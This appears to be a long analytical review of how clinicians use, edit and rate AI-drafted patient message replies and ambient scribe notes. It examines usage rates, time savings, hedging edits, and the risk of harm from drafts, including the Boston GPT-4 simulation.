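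The 2.6% figure from Wisconsin is the share of all 7,605 drafts that physicians sent with little or no change. Physicians never used most of the 7,605, so a fairer measure of editing counts only the 1,327 that they did use. Afshar and colleagues used a form of edit distance to score each draft's similarity to the sent message from 0 to 1. They called a pair "similar" from about two-thirds and "nearly identical" from 0.975. The counts below assume that physicians had used every draft that scored above two-thirds, which seems safe.

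| Similarity of draft to sent reply | Drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical | 202 | 15% |
| Similar | 502 | 38% |
| Different | 623 | 47% |

Physicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged, and heavily rewrote nearly half. Only 18 drafts went out with no changes. A 400-character reply still counted as "nearly identical" with about ten characters of edits, which is enough for a new signature or a different dose.

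Groningen's figures are broadly similar. Of the replies that doctors there started from a draft, 43% passed the cutoff, and in those the doctors kept most of the draft's wording. In both hospitals, roughly half the drafts that clinicians opened ended up quite different. Guo and colleagues describe a "near-universal need for clinician edits" across the live pilots in their review.

In one example from San Diego, most of the medical content in the physician's reply was new, though at 173 words it was about as long as the 160-word draft. The patient was losing weight on a prescription drug and had found a pharmacy with a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The physician instead wrote that the dose was fairly high, mentioned the risk of side effects and asked what the patient thought. The draft also said the physician would check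 whether the patient needed further tests. The physician had already checked, and wrote that none seemed necessary before the next appointment. The physician kept the greeting, the congratulations on a COVID vaccination and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand.

Doctors sometimes supply warmth that the draft lacks, as well as medical content. In an example from Groningen, a patient had asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then, but expressed no sympathy. The doctor's reply opened by saying how annoying stomach flu is and wished the patient well. It also told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the test value was high.

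### Better prompts and newer models

Hospitals can't retrain GPT-4, so most have tried to improve the drafts by rewriting the prompt. The Wisconsin team used the most elaborate method. Specialists in clinical computing wrote a first prompt, and ChatGPT paraphrased it 20 times. The team kept the five paraphrases with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, on the theory that models follow familiar wording more reliably. They added a few sample messages and replies, generated 25 drafts from the candidates and chose the prompt whose drafts were closest in meaning to a set of reference answers. Those answers were synthetic, so the method favored the specialists' idea of a good reply, which may differ from what a busy dermatologist would send.

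The new prompt didn't increase use. Physicians used 20% of drafts before the change (778 of 3,882) and 15% after it (549 of 3,723), and the decline remained after Afshar and colleagues adjusted for differences between physicians. The share of drafts that physicians marked "thumbs down" also fell, from 12.0% to 8.2%. The researchers take this as a sign of better drafts, but it could also mean that physicians were losing interest, since those who stop looking at drafts won't rate them.

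The editing data give some support to the researchers' interpretation. Physicians heavily rewrote about 50% of the drafts they used under the old prompt and 43% under the new one, as one would expect if the drafts had improved. The physicians may also have become choosier about which drafts to open.

In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined its prompts, and physicians accounted for much of the increase. The overall rate of 19.4% is so close to the final 20% that most of the replies must have come after the improvement. New York's result is better than Wisconsin's, but neither hospital kept a group of clinicians on the old prompt for comparison. Use in New York may have risen partly because staff got used to the tool over ten months.

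The information in a prompt may matter more than its wording. Colorado's team added the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note and asked for shorter replies. The model could then interpret one patient's "knuckle swallow" as swollen knuckles and connect them to the rheumatoid arthritis in the note. Another draft reminded a patient with menopause symptoms to continue a plant-based diet that the doctor had suggested. Even so, staff used only 12% of drafts over the whole study. English and colleagues don't give separate rates for each version of the prompt, so the later versions may have had a higher rate.

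Clinicians' ratings of drafts can be much higher than their use of them. In a study by Yan and colleagues, summarised by Hu and colleagues, physicians judged more drafts fit to send or edit after the team revised the prompt, and rated 74% as helpful. Most of the 40 primary care clinicians who answered a later survey wanted to keep the tool, and 72% believed it could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could save them inbox time.

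A newer model might change these results, but the evidence so far comes mainly from tests outside live care, such as the Dartmouth study of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another such test, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages. They preferred drafts from two systems that the hospital ran itself to drafts from Epic's tool, and they expected those drafts to need less editing. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. However, the researchers had selected the messages, and clinicians' estimates of how much they would edit are weaker evidence than logs of actual edits. Wang and Wang searched the literature in August 2026, and their discussion of how drafted replies affect workload and time still relies on the Stanford pilot and the pilot with 38%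 use.

### Why a draft can shorten writing and save no time

Drafts give clinicians more to read before they start writing. In San Diego, physicians had typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds answering it. Access to drafts increased reading time by 22%, or about six seconds. Writing time fell by an estimated 6%, or about four seconds, but that difference could be due to chance. The extra reading therefore roughly cancelled out any time saved in writing.

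Tai-Seale and colleagues recruited enough physicians to detect a 20% reduction in time, so their trial could have missed a smaller one. The plausible change in writing time ranged from a 17% decrease to a 6% increase. Writing time may therefore have fallen modestly, but reading time clearly increased.

The same trade-off appeared on a larger scale among doctors in Groningen. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft read for a median of 53 seconds before starting, against 34 for those who chose a blank page, and then wrote for 74 seconds instead of 88. Their replies were also longer, with a median of 54 words against 34. Writing from a draft was therefore much faster per word, but the total time was about the same, so doctors only gained if the extra words were useful to the patient. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues point out that longer messages may seem more caring but can also make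 the important part harder to find. They didn't ask patients which they preferred.

New York is the main site to report faster replies, which took a median of 24 seconds less when staff started from a draft. Staff chose which drafts to use, so they may have picked the easier messages, and the comparison leaves out the drafts that nobody used. For every 100 messages, New York's software wrote 100 drafts and staff sent about 20 replies, about four of which started from a draft. Those four replies would save about 96 seconds in total, which staff would lose if they spent one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it explains why NYU Tandon can report a 7% saving and also say that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset it. The researchers suggest writing drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

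Using drafts often doesn't guarantee that staff save time. Stanford's pharmacists used drafts the most and were the most enthusiastic about recommending them, yet their average reply took 54 seconds longer than before the pilot, mostly because of extra reading. There were only eight pharmacists, so the increase could be due to chance. But in the much larger pilot with 38% use, clinicians used drafts more often than support staff and saved only three seconds per response, while support staff saved 23.

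If drafts don't save time, it's unclear why Stanford's clinicians reported a much lower task load. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft may make it easier to begin a reply, even if finishing it takes as long. That is plausible, but the average Stanford clinician used fewer than two drafts a week, which seems too few to lower task load scores by 14 points out of 100. Perhaps the survey respondents used more drafts than their colleagues, found it helpful to read drafts they didn't use, or were simply enthusiastic about a new tool.

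### What low use can mean

A log records that a clinician started from a blank page, but not why. Clinicians may be choosing sensibly, since many messages need only a line or two. In Groningen, the replies doctors wrote from scratch were shorter (a median of 34 words) than the drafts they didn't use (49 words). A doctor who can answer in one sentence loses time by cutting down a paragraph. The other findings from New York fit this explanation, because staff there preferred drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians liked a neutral tone, while support staff were more receptive to a warm one.

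Poor drafts are another possible reason, though they can't easily account for all of the disuse. Some drafts were poor, like the one about the nostril, and San Diego's physicians complained of an "overly nice" tone and too many suggestions to book an appointment. But in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians at NYU judged AI drafts comparable in quality to replies from health professionals and better in communication style, although the AI drafts were longer and harder to read. In live use at NYU, staff still started about four-fifths of their replies without the draft. Raters judge a draft apart from the rest of their day's work, while a clinician at work compares it with the reply she already has in mind, and may know things about the patient that were available to neither the rater nor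 the model.

Habit is a third possible explanation. New York's staff could start from the draft, open a blank reply next to it, or keep using the ordinary reply button they had before the tool. Staff who always click the ordinary button may never have considered the draft. Afshar and colleagues suspect something similar in Wisconsin, where physicians may have formed their opinions of the tool in the first months and not reconsidered them after the prompt improved.

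How a hospital should respond depends on why clinicians don't use the drafts. If they don't need them, it should produce fewer. If the drafts are poor, it should improve the prompts or give the model more of the patient's chart. If clinicians ignore drafts out of habit, it should offer training. A higher rate of use is an improvement only in the last two cases.

High use is also hard to interpret. In Colorado, eight of the 12 nurses agreed that the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. The nurses may have been right about the simpler messages they handled, or they may have trusted the drafts too much. The survey measured their confidence, but nobody compared it with errors in the replies they sent.

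## What do clinicians change in notes drafted by ambient scribes?

Most of the edits clinicians make to an ambient scribe's draft involve clinical details such as tests, symptoms and drugs. Clinicians also cut a good deal of text, but they edit terminology or tone much less often. Most of this evidence comes from one research group at the University of California, Irvine, which compared drafts with signed notes and later interviewed clinicians about their editing. The group's studies cover a single health system and probably share some notes, so they can't independently confirm each other's results.

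### Tests, symptoms and drugs

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* covers 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Every note in the sample contained edits, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians edit. Eight coders grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences, and could give an edit several labels.

| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
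|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age or other personal details | 8.8% |
| Lay or clinical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | 3.1% |

Some of these edits were short but important. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Another clinician changed a hospital admission to a visit to the emergency department. Other edits added details that a specialist would expect. Cardiologists recorded how much exertion brought on a patient's breathlessness, and a hand surgeon replaced a general description with measurements for individual fingers.

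The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the categories mean little. Differences between the two scribe vendors also mean little. Medication came up in 32% of edits to Vendor A's drafts and 22% of edits to Vendor B's. But 20 of the 22 rheumatology notes came from Vendor A and 14 of the 15 orthopaedic notes came from Vendor B, and rheumatologists may have more to write about drugs.

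### Less text, but not a more clinical vocabulary

Scribes' drafts contain many everyday expressions from the conversation. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians replace these with clinical terms. The researchers compared 71,173 draft note sections with the signed versions, from 34,726 encounters between December 2023 and April 2025 in which 241 clinicians used Abridge's scribe. They searched both versions for terms from a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of everyday and clinical terms, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension".

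Between draft and signed note, the number of lay terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms fell by 29.1%. Clinical terms went from 54.2% of all dictionary terms to 53.9%, so these totals show no shift towards clinical language. The researchers counted terms without dividing by the length of the text, so the simplest explanation for both falls is that clinicians shortened the notes, although the paper describes the change as a fall in the "density" of terminology.

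Cho and colleagues also looked for direct swaps, in which a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent newly appeared there. They found 7,576 swaps in 4,114 sections, or 5.8% of the total. According to the paper, swaps account for 1.2% of all deletions of lay terms. The deletions it lists for the four types of section add up to about 1.02 million, however, which makes the share 0.7%. (Dividing by the deletions in patient histories alone gives 1.2%.)

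The method can miss real swaps and count false ones. If a draft already contained "hypertension" in one sentence, the method would miss a doctor's change from "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in another. It could also count a swap when a doctor deleted a lay term from one sentence and used the clinical term in an unrelated one. Many of the most frequent swaps also had little to do with lay language. "Therapy" became "treatment" in 99 sections and "medication" became "drug" in 96, while "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in only ten.

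Editing varied by section:

| Section | Lay terms deleted, average | Share of lay terms deleted | Clinical terms added, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.8 | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 34.7% | 9.2 |
| Results | 5.3 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
| Physical exam | 3.4 | 59.4% | 2.2 |

Clinicians made the most deletions in the history and the assessment, which Cho and colleagues conclude are the most intensively edited sections. But clinicians removed a larger share of the lay terms in results and physical exams. The assessment and plan, where the doctor explains the diagnosis and proposes treatment, had the most new clinical terms and 59% of the swaps. The scribe has the least information for this section if the doctor hasn't explained her reasoning aloud.

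Clinicians also differed widely. The researchers sorted 207 of them into three groups, using a method that requires choosing the number of groups beforehand. The 175 moderate editors removed an average of 16.5 lay terms, the 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133, and the other four clinicians left the terminology unchanged in every section. The average draft contained only about 108 lay terms, so the heavy editors must have started with unusually long drafts. The groups may therefore reflect the length of the drafts as much as clinicians' habits.

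The median reduction in lay terms was 13 for surgeons, 10 in primary care and 7 in medical specialties, but these differences could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues suggest that they arise because specialties use different sections of the note, but this doesn't fit their data very well. The specialty comparison covers 34,569 sections in total, exactly the number of patient histories in the study, so it seems to include only histories.

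### Do clinicians make notes more cautious?

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "likely" or "cannot rule out". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied hedges in 62,811 pairs of draft and signed note sections from two vendors' scribes. Their software matched each draft sentence with a similar sentence in the signed note. Unless the two were nearly identical, it treated the sentence as rewritten and searched the changed words for 536 hedging terms.

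In 84% of sections, the text that clinicians rewrote contained no hedges before or after editing. Clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it from 3,135. When the researchers scored each change for certainty, 3,440 sections had become less certain and 2,516 more certain. They conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

The number of hedges may have risen mostly because clinicians added words. Hedges in the rewritten passages rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the passages also became 43% longer. The rate was about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. Length also affects the certainty scores, because the list contains 386 terms that express uncertainty and only 46 that express certainty. A clinician who adds a sentence of ordinary medical prose is therefore likely to make the section score as more uncertain. The list includes "or" and "if",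 and swapping one for the other accounts for two of the four most common replacements.

The comparison also leaves out the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted altogether. Clinicians rewrote 52,542 sentences and inserted 165,939 new ones, which contained 77,981 hedges. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many hedges the deleted sentences contained, so the signed notes could have had more hedges than the drafts, or fewer.

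There is better evidence that clinicians soften particular statements. The most common replacement, made 71 times, was changing "likely" to "possibly". In the study of 200 notes, clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and one changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test. Changes to how certain a statement sounded made up only 4% of edits in that study, but they can affect whether the next doctor treats a diagnosis as settled.

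The shift towards uncertainty was somewhat stronger in Vendor B's drafts than in Vendor A's, and about the same in primary care as in specialist care. Dermatologists' edits shifted the notes furthest towards uncertainty, while urologists' and endocrinologists' edits shifted them towards certainty. Zhou and colleagues didn't adjust for the mix of specialties using each vendor's product, so the difference between vendors may be unrelated to their software.

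### Clinicians' reasons

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 15 primary care clinicians and 15 specialists at Irvine about their use of Abridge's scribe. They showed the clinicians examples of edits, asked what would lead a clinician to make them, and grouped the answers into four reasons.

| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Specialists (of 15) |
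|---|---|---|
| Keep the record accurate | 11 | 6 |
| Add detail the specialty needs | 12 | 13 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 12 | 13 |
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

In some of the errors clinicians described, the scribe misidentified who was speaking or who was being discussed. One draft said the patient had received a transplant, but the recipient was the patient's spouse. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a chemotherapy order for someone else, and the scribe included it in the note. Other drafts made a doctor's tentative remark sound definite. One clinician said that unless she explained that a test was meant to confirm a diagnosis, the draft recorded the diagnosis as confirmed.

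Billing requires details that would sound odd in conversation with a patient. A neurosurgeon had to record how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, or the insurer would not approve surgery. An oncologist had to list everything covered in a consent discussion, in more detail than would be natural when talking to the patient. Clinicians also recorded options they had discussed and rejected, because time spent on them could justify a higher charge.

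Professional style was the most widely mentioned reason, but it may not account for most edits, because a clinician who mentioned style once counted the same as one who fixes it in every note. The researchers had also chosen the examples to illustrate patterns from their earlier work, including conversational wording and excessive certainty, which probably prompted clinicians to talk about those patterns. Nearly all the participants used the scribe frequently, so clinicians who gave it up because of the editing are largely missing. Two of the interviewees who checked the researchers' interpretation have the same initials as two of the paper's authors, so the check may not have been independent.

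*Listening to the note*, another study of clinicians' views, found that scribes created new work because clinicians had to adapt the drafts to local conventions and intended readers. Clinicians reported little benefit in hospital wards and procedure-heavy settings where notes already followed a standard form. This fits one Irvine specialist's complaint that the drafts sounded like a general internist's.

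Some clinicians avoid edits by speaking differently during the visit. If a patient points to a rash, the doctor says aloud that it is on the right arm. Others narrate the examination or summarise the plan for each problem before the patient leaves. This can reduce corrections, but clinicians are then doing part of the documentation work during the consultation, which a count of edits doesn't include. Guo and colleagues also warn that patients may find the extra medical terms confusing.

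### Telling the purposes apart

Comparing a draft with the final note shows what changed, but usually not why. If "neuropathy due to diabetes" becomes "neuropathy likely due to diabetes", the doctor may be restoring a "likely" that she said aloud, or adding a doubt that she didn't voice. She may also want legal protection in case she is wrong. One interviewee said that doctors have to write "likely" here because there are always other possible causes, while another described "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection.

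| Purpose | Example | Evidence needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Remove the spouse's transplant from the patient's history | The recording or the patient's chart |
| Add unspoken reasoning | Explain why lupus is unlikely | The recording, and the clinician's own account |
| Change terminology | Replace "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", its generic name | The draft and the signed note |
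| Satisfy billing or legal rules | Record weeks of physical therapy | The rules, and the clinician's own account |
| Change style | Turn a paragraph into a numbered plan | The draft and the signed note |

The paired texts are therefore good evidence for changes of style and for some changes of terminology. Changes of terminology can be hard to classify because they may also change the meaning. The coders' instructions define a change from lay to clinical wording as one that preserves the meaning, and give replacing "pain" with "myalgia" as an example. But myalgia is muscle pain, so this edit also specifies the kind of pain. Another edit in the same study replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", which may be a different finding.

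To separate corrections from additions, researchers need to know what information the scribe had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers with ties to Abridge, covered 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. The researchers used a language model to look for edits to the assessment and plan that the scribe's input didn't support, and it flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers checked 20 encounters and judged 80% of them to be correctly flagged, so the team estimated that 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80) contained at least one unsupported edit.

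This estimate is much less precise than one would expect from 30,000 encounters, because it depends on only those 20 checks. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 33% to 52%. The calculation also corrects for notes the model wrongly flagged but not for any it missed, and counting those would raise the figure.

An unsupported edit may still be correct, because the clinician may have seen something during the examination, read it in the chart or worked it out afterwards. If the estimate is roughly right, a large share of notes contain information that no scribe could have drafted from its input. But unsupported edits also include details added for billing, and Jeong and colleagues don't estimate how many of the edits contain clinical reasoning.

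The distinction also matters if vendors use clinicians' edits to improve their scribes. A model trained to reproduce information that wasn't in its input may learn to make things up. Jeong and colleagues tested this with partly synthetic edits to hospital discharge summaries. Models trained on all the edits wrote more unsupported content, but filtering out unsupported edits and personal preferences before training largely prevented this.

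### What clinicians say about how much they edit

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used Abridge's scribe for three months from December 2024. The clinicians reported that 84% of notes needed edits to less than a quarter of the content, and about 8% needed edits to more than half.

These percentages come from 494 rated notes, about 2% of the more than 25,600 that the scribe drafted. Harvey and colleagues don't explain how clinicians came to rate these notes, so the notes may not be typical. The clinicians also estimated the amount of editing themselves, and a clinician may remember correcting a wrong dose as a minor edit because it was quick.

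The Irvine data are compatible with light editing of a typical note. The median note lost 18 lay terms and 23 clinical terms, while the average draft contained about 108 and 127, respectively. By this rough comparison, a typical note lost less than a fifth of its terms, and the overall drop was larger, at 28–29%, because some clinicians cut much more. But these are net figures. A doctor who deletes ten terms and adds ten others would show no change, so clinicians must have edited more than the figures show.

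Harvey and colleagues also found that notes became 7% longer during the pilot among clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. This is consistent with the finding that Irvine's clinicians cut text, because a signed note can be shorter than the scribe's draft but longer than the note the doctor would have typed.

### How much time scribes save

The strongest evidence on how long physicians spend in notes comes from a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. It ran for two months from November 2024 and measured time using the record system's logs.

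| | Microsoft's DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time in notes, relative to usual practice | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | −9.4% to +5.9% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| Change in task load (scale of 0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |

Nabla saved a modest amount of time, and DAX may have saved none. But the confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the trial is weak evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

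The averages include visits in which physicians didn't use their scribe. If Nabla had no effect on those visits, and if visits with and without it would otherwise have taken equally long to document, a 9.5% saving overall would mean a saving of about 32% in the visits where physicians used it. But physicians chose when to turn the scribe on and may have picked the visits where it would help most, so a hospital that required it for every visit couldn't count on saving 32%.

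As with drafted replies, physicians may feel less burdened even when they save little time. Task load fell by at least as much with DAX as with Nabla, though the physicians knew which group they were in.

In Hawaii, the scribe's 45 most frequent users cut their time in notes from 7.1 to 5.6 minutes per appointment. This saved them about 14 minutes a day, close to the figure from the five academic centres. The Hawaii pilot had no control group, and clinicians whom the scribe slowed down were probably less likely to become frequent users, so it may save other clinicians less time.

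Clinicians in the Hawaii pilot believed they had saved far more time than their logs show. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. Among the 45 frequent users, logged after-hours work fell from 27 to 24 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The survey included all 79 clinicians, not just these 45, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If clinicians misjudge their time this badly, their estimates of how much they edit may be unreliable too.

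### Why a time saving can't show careful review

Time in notes is the total time spent typing, reading and correcting. A scribe can reduce it by doing the typing, but it falls most when the doctor also signs the draft without reading it. Neither the trial nor the Hawaii pilot reports review time separately.

A lack of time savings is equally hard to interpret. Physicians using DAX may have used the time they saved on typing to check the drafts closely, turn paragraphs into bullet points, or copy text between programs. *For the record* describes a comparison of several scribes, most of which required clinicians to copy and paste the draft into the patient's record. If a doctor edits the draft in the scribe's own app before pasting it, the record system may not log that time.

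Frequent users' notes in the Hawaii pilot averaged 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words. By a rough estimate, a doctor would need just over four minutes to read one in full at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading. Doctors' logged time for all work on notes averaged 5.6 minutes per appointment, which would leave less than a minute and a half for corrections and typing. Doctors may reasonably skim the lists of drugs or test results that notes often include, so they could still have checked the scribe's text properly. But a hospital that wanted to cut the average much below four minutes would need shorter notes or have to accept that doctors weren't reading them in full.

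## Would drafted replies harm patients if sent unedited?

Most drafted replies probably wouldn't harm patients if sent unedited, but a small share could do serious harm. The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 simulation with GPT-4, in which doctors saw a risk of severe harm or death in 12 of 156 assessments. Researchers who checked drafted replies to real patient messages found errors much more often, but they didn't rate how dangerous the errors were.

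### A simulation with 100 cancer messages

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) ran the simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and reported it in *The effect of using a large language model*. An oncologist wrote a few sample cases, GPT-4 produced 100 similar ones, and the oncologist revised these to make them realistic. Each case had a message from an invented cancer patient and the background a doctor would find in the chart, including medications and a summary of the latest visit. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each message.

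Six radiation oncologists, all co-authors of the paper, first answered 26 messages each from scratch, as they would in practice. Each then received 26 messages with drafts by GPT-4, edited the drafts until they were fit to send, and answered survey questions about each one. The doctors didn't know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of their assessments they thought a human had.

Six doctors each assessed 26 drafts, making 156 assessments in total. They considered the draft acceptable without edits in 91 (58%) and the risk of harm low in 128 (82%). They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and of death in one (0.6%). The other 16 risk ratings presumably fell between low and severe.

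### What the 7% counts

Many accounts of the study treat the 7.1% as a share of drafts. Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, announced that 7.1% of GPT-4's responses could pose a risk to the patient if left unedited. Becker's Hospital Review repeated this in *Mass General Brigham*. Hu and colleagues wrote in a systematic review that 7% of AI-generated replies posed a risk of severe harm or death.

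The 7.1% is actually a share of doctors' assessments. Two doctors assessed each of 56 drafts and one doctor assessed each of the other 44, which makes 156 assessments of 100 drafts. If pairs of doctors always agreed about the most dangerous drafts, the 12 assessments of severe harm or death could have come from as few as six drafts. If they never agreed, they came from 12. So at least one doctor saw a risk of severe harm or death in somewhere between 6% and 12% of the drafts. (The abstract of the preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), adds to the confusion by giving the figure as 11 of 156, or 7.7%. The percentage is right for 12.)

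The press release also leaves out the word "severe", which makes the other 93% sound harmless, but doctors rated the risk as more than low in 18% of their assessments. Becker's overstates the risk by implying that every draft in need of editing was a danger to patients. The doctors wanted edits in 42% of their assessments, so they must often have had reasons other than danger to patients.

None of these figures measures the rate of harm among real patients. The doctors in Boston thought the patient was describing a severe medical event in 22% of first-stage cases and 34% of second-stage ones, whereas many portal messages ask for a refill or a form. Ordinary messages probably contain fewer emergencies, so the software would have fewer chances to write a dangerous reply. On the other hand, GPT-4 helped write the messages it answered, and these may have been clearer and more complete than those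 real patients send. The sample was also so small that sampling error alone could put the true share of such assessments between about 4% and 13%.

The same doctors rated and edited the drafts, so a dangerous draft that nobody recognised as dangerous counts as safe. They made larger edits to the drafts they considered harmful, which suggests that they dealt with the dangers they saw but doesn't show how many they missed. In another simulation, reported in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

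### Most of the harmful drafts misjudged urgency

In most of the harmful drafts, GPT-4 misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. According to Mass General Brigham, these drafts usually failed to tell the patient to seek care immediately. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's medical exam scores are a poor guide to its safety in drafting replies, because drafts were often harmful for reasons other than gaps in medical knowledge.

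A reply can be dangerous without containing a false statement. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy reports a fever. A draft could accurately explain that infections often cause fevers and suggest rest and fluids. But chemotherapy weakens the immune system, so this patient may need antibiotics within hours. A doctor who checks the draft sentence by sentence could find each one correct and still miss that the draft doesn't tell the patient to seek urgent care.

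### Longer replies with less direct advice

The study's other main result concerns what the doctors wrote when they had a draft.

| | Written from scratch | GPT-4's draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (words) | 34 | 169 | 160 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 67 | 45 | 46 |
| Agreement between doctors on content (mean kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

Editing made the drafts only nine words shorter on average, so the final replies were nearly five times as long as the ones doctors wrote themselves. They were also harder to read.

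The researchers sorted the content of every reply into ten categories. Compared with the doctors' own replies, GPT-4's drafts less often included instructions to come in, whether urgently or not, or actions the doctor would take, such as ordering a test. They more often included long explanations of the condition, suggestions for self-care and advice on what to do if things got worse. The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts, though doctors made some of the advice more direct. The words they most often added included "to come in", and those they most often removed included "it is important".

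It's less certain that drafts led doctors to recommend urgent care less often. Chen and colleagues had two edited replies for each of 56 messages, and ran the comparison once with each set of replies. They report in the preprint that the drop in urgent recommendations was significant in only one of the two comparisons.

Drafts also made doctors' replies more alike. Kappa allows for agreement by chance:

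kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each included self-care advice in half of their replies, they would agree on half of the messages by chance alone. A kappa of 0.10 would then mean they agreed on 55% of messages, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on 76%.

### Consistency or anchoring?

Chen and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. Patients may get fuller and more consistent answers, whichever doctor replies. But the drafts may also cause anchoring, pulling doctors towards advice they would not otherwise have given. Chen and colleagues suspect that doctors sometimes adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient when they were supposed to use it to express their own.

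The rise in kappa doesn't help much in choosing between these readings. Two doctors who start from the same text will agree more even if neither has thought about it. If neither changed a word, their kappa would be 1, whether the draft was excellent or dangerous. A kappa of 0.52 suggests that doctors changed the content quite often, and not always in the same way.

The loss of direct advice is better evidence of anchoring. The same six doctors more often told patients to come in when they wrote their own replies, and their views on medicine probably didn't change between the two stages. They also don't seem to have thought the cases were milder when they had a draft, since they rated more of them as severe. But fewer instructions to come in could also be an improvement. A doctor writing 34 words may find it quickest to ask the patient to come in, while a longer reply may explain enough to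 make the visit unnecessary. Nobody rated the doctors' own replies or the edited drafts for harm, so the study can't show which were safer.

The design also limits what one can conclude. Every doctor wrote replies from scratch before editing drafts, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference. According to the preprint, the second-stage messages were new, which would have prevented doctors from reusing their earlier answers but also means that different doctors wrote the from-scratch reply and edited the draft for any one message. Doctors were also told to answer as they normally would in the first stage but to make a draft acceptable in the second, and a doctor who only has to make a draft acceptable has little reason to delete sound advice she wouldn't have bothered to write.

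The drafts clearly influenced the content of the replies. They probably also influenced the doctors' clinical judgement, but the study doesn't establish this. To test it, researchers would need to randomise the order and have each doctor record a plan for the patient before seeing the draft.

The direction of any such influence probably depends on the prompt. By the doctors' own standard, GPT-4's drafts in Boston recommended too few visits, while physicians in San Diego complained that Epic's drafts, also written by GPT-4, suggested too many.

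### Errors in drafts for real messages

Small and colleagues showed their 16 primary care physicians GPT-4's drafts and replies that staff had sent to real patients, without saying which were which. The physicians preferred the draft to a blank page in 69% of cases and preferred the staff reply to a blank page in 65%. When they found the information inadequate, they called 62% of staff replies incomplete, compared with 33% of drafts, and 30% of drafts irrelevant, compared with 13% of staff replies. Some physicians also complained that drafts were insensitive to urgency, as in Boston.

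The comparison probably left out some of the messages where a wrong answer would matter most. The researchers excluded 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed, because a rater would have needed outside information such as laboratory values or drug names to judge the reply.

The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give the same reply identical scores and about 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.11 for the quality of information and 0.01 for whether a draft was usable. Physicians may agree more about danger than about usefulness, but this low agreement is a reason to be cautious about harm ratings made by only one person, as they were for 44 of the 100 drafts in Boston.

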